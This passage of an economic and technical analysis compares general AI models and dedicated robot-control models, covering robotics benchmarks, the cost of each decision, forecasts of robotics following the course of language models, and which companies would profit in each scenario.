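Better tools helped a lot. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a marker on the camera image to check what was there and how far away it was. The general models did better still when they could accept or change each movement proposed by MolmoAct, an open control model. But on familiar tasks, they all did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because they changed correct movements. They were useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, though only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them.

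No model managed to steer a real four-legged Unitree robot one lap around an office hallway. One walked the robot into a small bin and dragged the bin a couple of metres. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it.

General models have become much better at writing robot software. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes to connect to a robot dog's sensors and write the programs for four tasks. A team of Anthropic employees had needed 181 minutes with an older Claude's help, and another team had needed 361 minutes without it. Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the dog to bring back a beach ball, a task that required constant small corrections.

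How well the code works depends on which functions it can call. The Decoder reports that in tests called CaP-X, even the strongest models failed most tasks unless researchers supplied ready-made functions, such as one for grasping an object. Gemini did best in CaP-X, according to *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body*, perhaps because Google trains it heavily on images and video. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary agents were good enough when a task mostly required planning.

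Google sells both kinds of model. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, one model plans the job, looks things up if necessary and passes each step in plain words to a second model, which moves the robot. Google offered the planner to any developer but the movement model only to selected partners. An earlier version ran a large model in the cloud and a small one on the robot, which cut the delay between seeing and moving to about a quarter of a second.

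By autumn 2026 general models were doing far better. In September, *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) argued that their old weaknesses were "starting to melt away" with Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. Isola, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares such a model to a puppeteer. It runs in the cloud, isn't tuned to any one machine, and could control a robot without new sensors or chips. Isola concedes that dedicated systems still perform far better and that delays and unreliability remain, but expects the ability to control robots to spread quickly because every connected robot is a tool these models could use.

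In November 易玉琴 reported that Astra had scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, well above any dedicated control model on the leaderboard, but each decision took 18.56 seconds. *AgenticLab* (2026) had found large gaps between how such agents perform in simulation and on real robots, so 74.8% probably overstates how well Astra could do in a warehouse.

Cost is another obstacle. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra makes ten decisions to move one object, each using 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, while the robot waits a total of about three minutes. At Astra's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, those decisions cost 60 cents. A worker who earns $20 an hour and moves 200 objects an hour costs 10 cents per object. But if the general model makes one decision and a control model then moves 100 similar objects, planning costs 0.06 cents per object. So general models are much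 more likely to take over planning than movement.

Open models are competing to do the planning too. In November the Chinese company SenseTime released SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, which decides whether to call a control model or write code. DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026) reports that the model averaged 34.7 points on RoboDojo, another simulated test, which was higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. On RoboLab, though, Astra scored well above SenseNova. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks, but these may not be the same tasks that SenseNova's score covers.

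### Will robotics repeat the course of language models?

In his talk at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* on 20 April, Fan argued that robots will develop in much the same stages as language models, an idea he calls "the great parallel". Language models first learned to predict the next word, then learned from examples of useful work, then improved by trial and error, and by 2026 were helping to do AI research. Robots, he argues, will first learn to predict how the physical world changes, then learn the movements that matter, and then practise until they are reliable. He is 95% certain that by 2040 robotics will reach its final stage, in which robots design and build better robots.

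Fan's forecast has consequences for prices, although he wasn't discussing them. He expects recordings of people steering robots, which yield perhaps three hours per robot per day, to become a negligible part of training data within a year or two. People wearing cameras could record 10 million hours in a year. If most of what a robot needs to learn is in video that any well-funded company can buy, one of the main advantages of early robot developers will shrink. Runway already reports that video from the web works as well as video of steered robots for the first stage of training.

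Competitors could also copy a finished control model, though more slowly than a language model, because they can't send a robot millions of questions over the internet. They could buy ten robots and record the camera footage and joint movements while the robots work. At 20 hours a day each, the robots would produce 73,000 hours of recordings in a year.

Robot control models could become even cheaper than language models, because some cost very little to run. π0.5, for example, needs little more than 8 gigabytes of memory and can run on a chip that the robot's owner has already bought. If an open model were as good as a closed one, the closed model's developer would therefore have almost nothing to charge for.

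Yet Anthropic has earned high margins on serving its models even though open models are only months behind. If robotics follows the same course, the leading developer could be very profitable for as long as it keeps releasing better models. A small lead may also be worth more in robotics, where mistakes can be dangerous.

The parallel may also fail. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a Berkeley thesis with Fan on its committee, starts by observing that robots do not yet benefit from scale as language models do, because robot data is expensive. Fortune doubted in January that faster AI progress would be enough, since companies still have to combine hardware, sensors and safety systems at a price customers will pay. Fan also has a stake in the forecast, because Nvidia would sell chips for every stage of it.

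### Who profits in each case

Suppose a factory robot costs $35,000 a year for the machine, repairs, chips and installation, and all the suppliers earn an ordinary profit. As with language models, a software developer can charge at most the value its product adds over the best free alternative. The table uses invented values for a year's work and ignores the cost of running the models.

| Outcome | Value with free software | Value with the best software | Developer's highest charge | Left for the robot maker or customer |
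|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed control models stay ahead | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Open control models catch up | $50,000 | $50,000 | nothing | $15,000 |
| A closed general model takes over planning | $50,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| An open general model comes close to it | $65,000 | $70,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

If closed control models stay ahead, profit goes to companies such as Physical Intelligence or Google, or to a robot maker that trains the best model itself, as Tesla and Figure hope to. But a short lead is worth little while there are so few robots. A developer that spent $100 million on a control model and charged $10,000 per robot per year would earn $3,333 per robot during a four-month lead, so it would need 30,000 robots to recover its costs in that time. That is more than twice the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. 易玉琴 thinks start-ups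 that sell control models must compete with both Nvidia's free models and the general ones, but that skill in delicate work, touch and fast reactions still protects them.

If open control models catch up, cheap software will make every robot more useful, as the argument requires. But so many companies make humanoids that competition would probably force them to pass most of the $15,000 on to customers. Unitree's spending on its own models would then do little to set its robots apart, while Nvidia would sell chips whether or not open models caught up.

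If general models took over the planning, the argument would reverse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would earn money from physical work as well as screen work, and the robot would become one more tool that their models call. A factory could change robots and keep the same planner, much as PC buyers could change manufacturers and keep Microsoft's operating system. The sums would be small at first. If developers had charged $20,000 a year for every humanoid shipped in 2025, they would have earned $260 million, or 0.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the same fee, a million robots would bring in $20 billion a year.

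Developers of general models can also earn money from robotics without their models controlling robots. *ENPIRE* (2026) lets coding agents improve a control model on real robots by resetting the scene, running the model, checking the result and trying again. A robotics company that uses such agents instead of engineers pays a model developer, even if its finished robots run entirely on open software.

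Robot makers have one defence against general models, which, as Isola notes, can control a machine only if its software gives them access to the sensors and motors. A maker could refuse access, or charge for it as Apple charges app developers. That might work for a maker whose robots do something no others can, but where a dozen companies sell similar machines, customers would buy from one that left access open.
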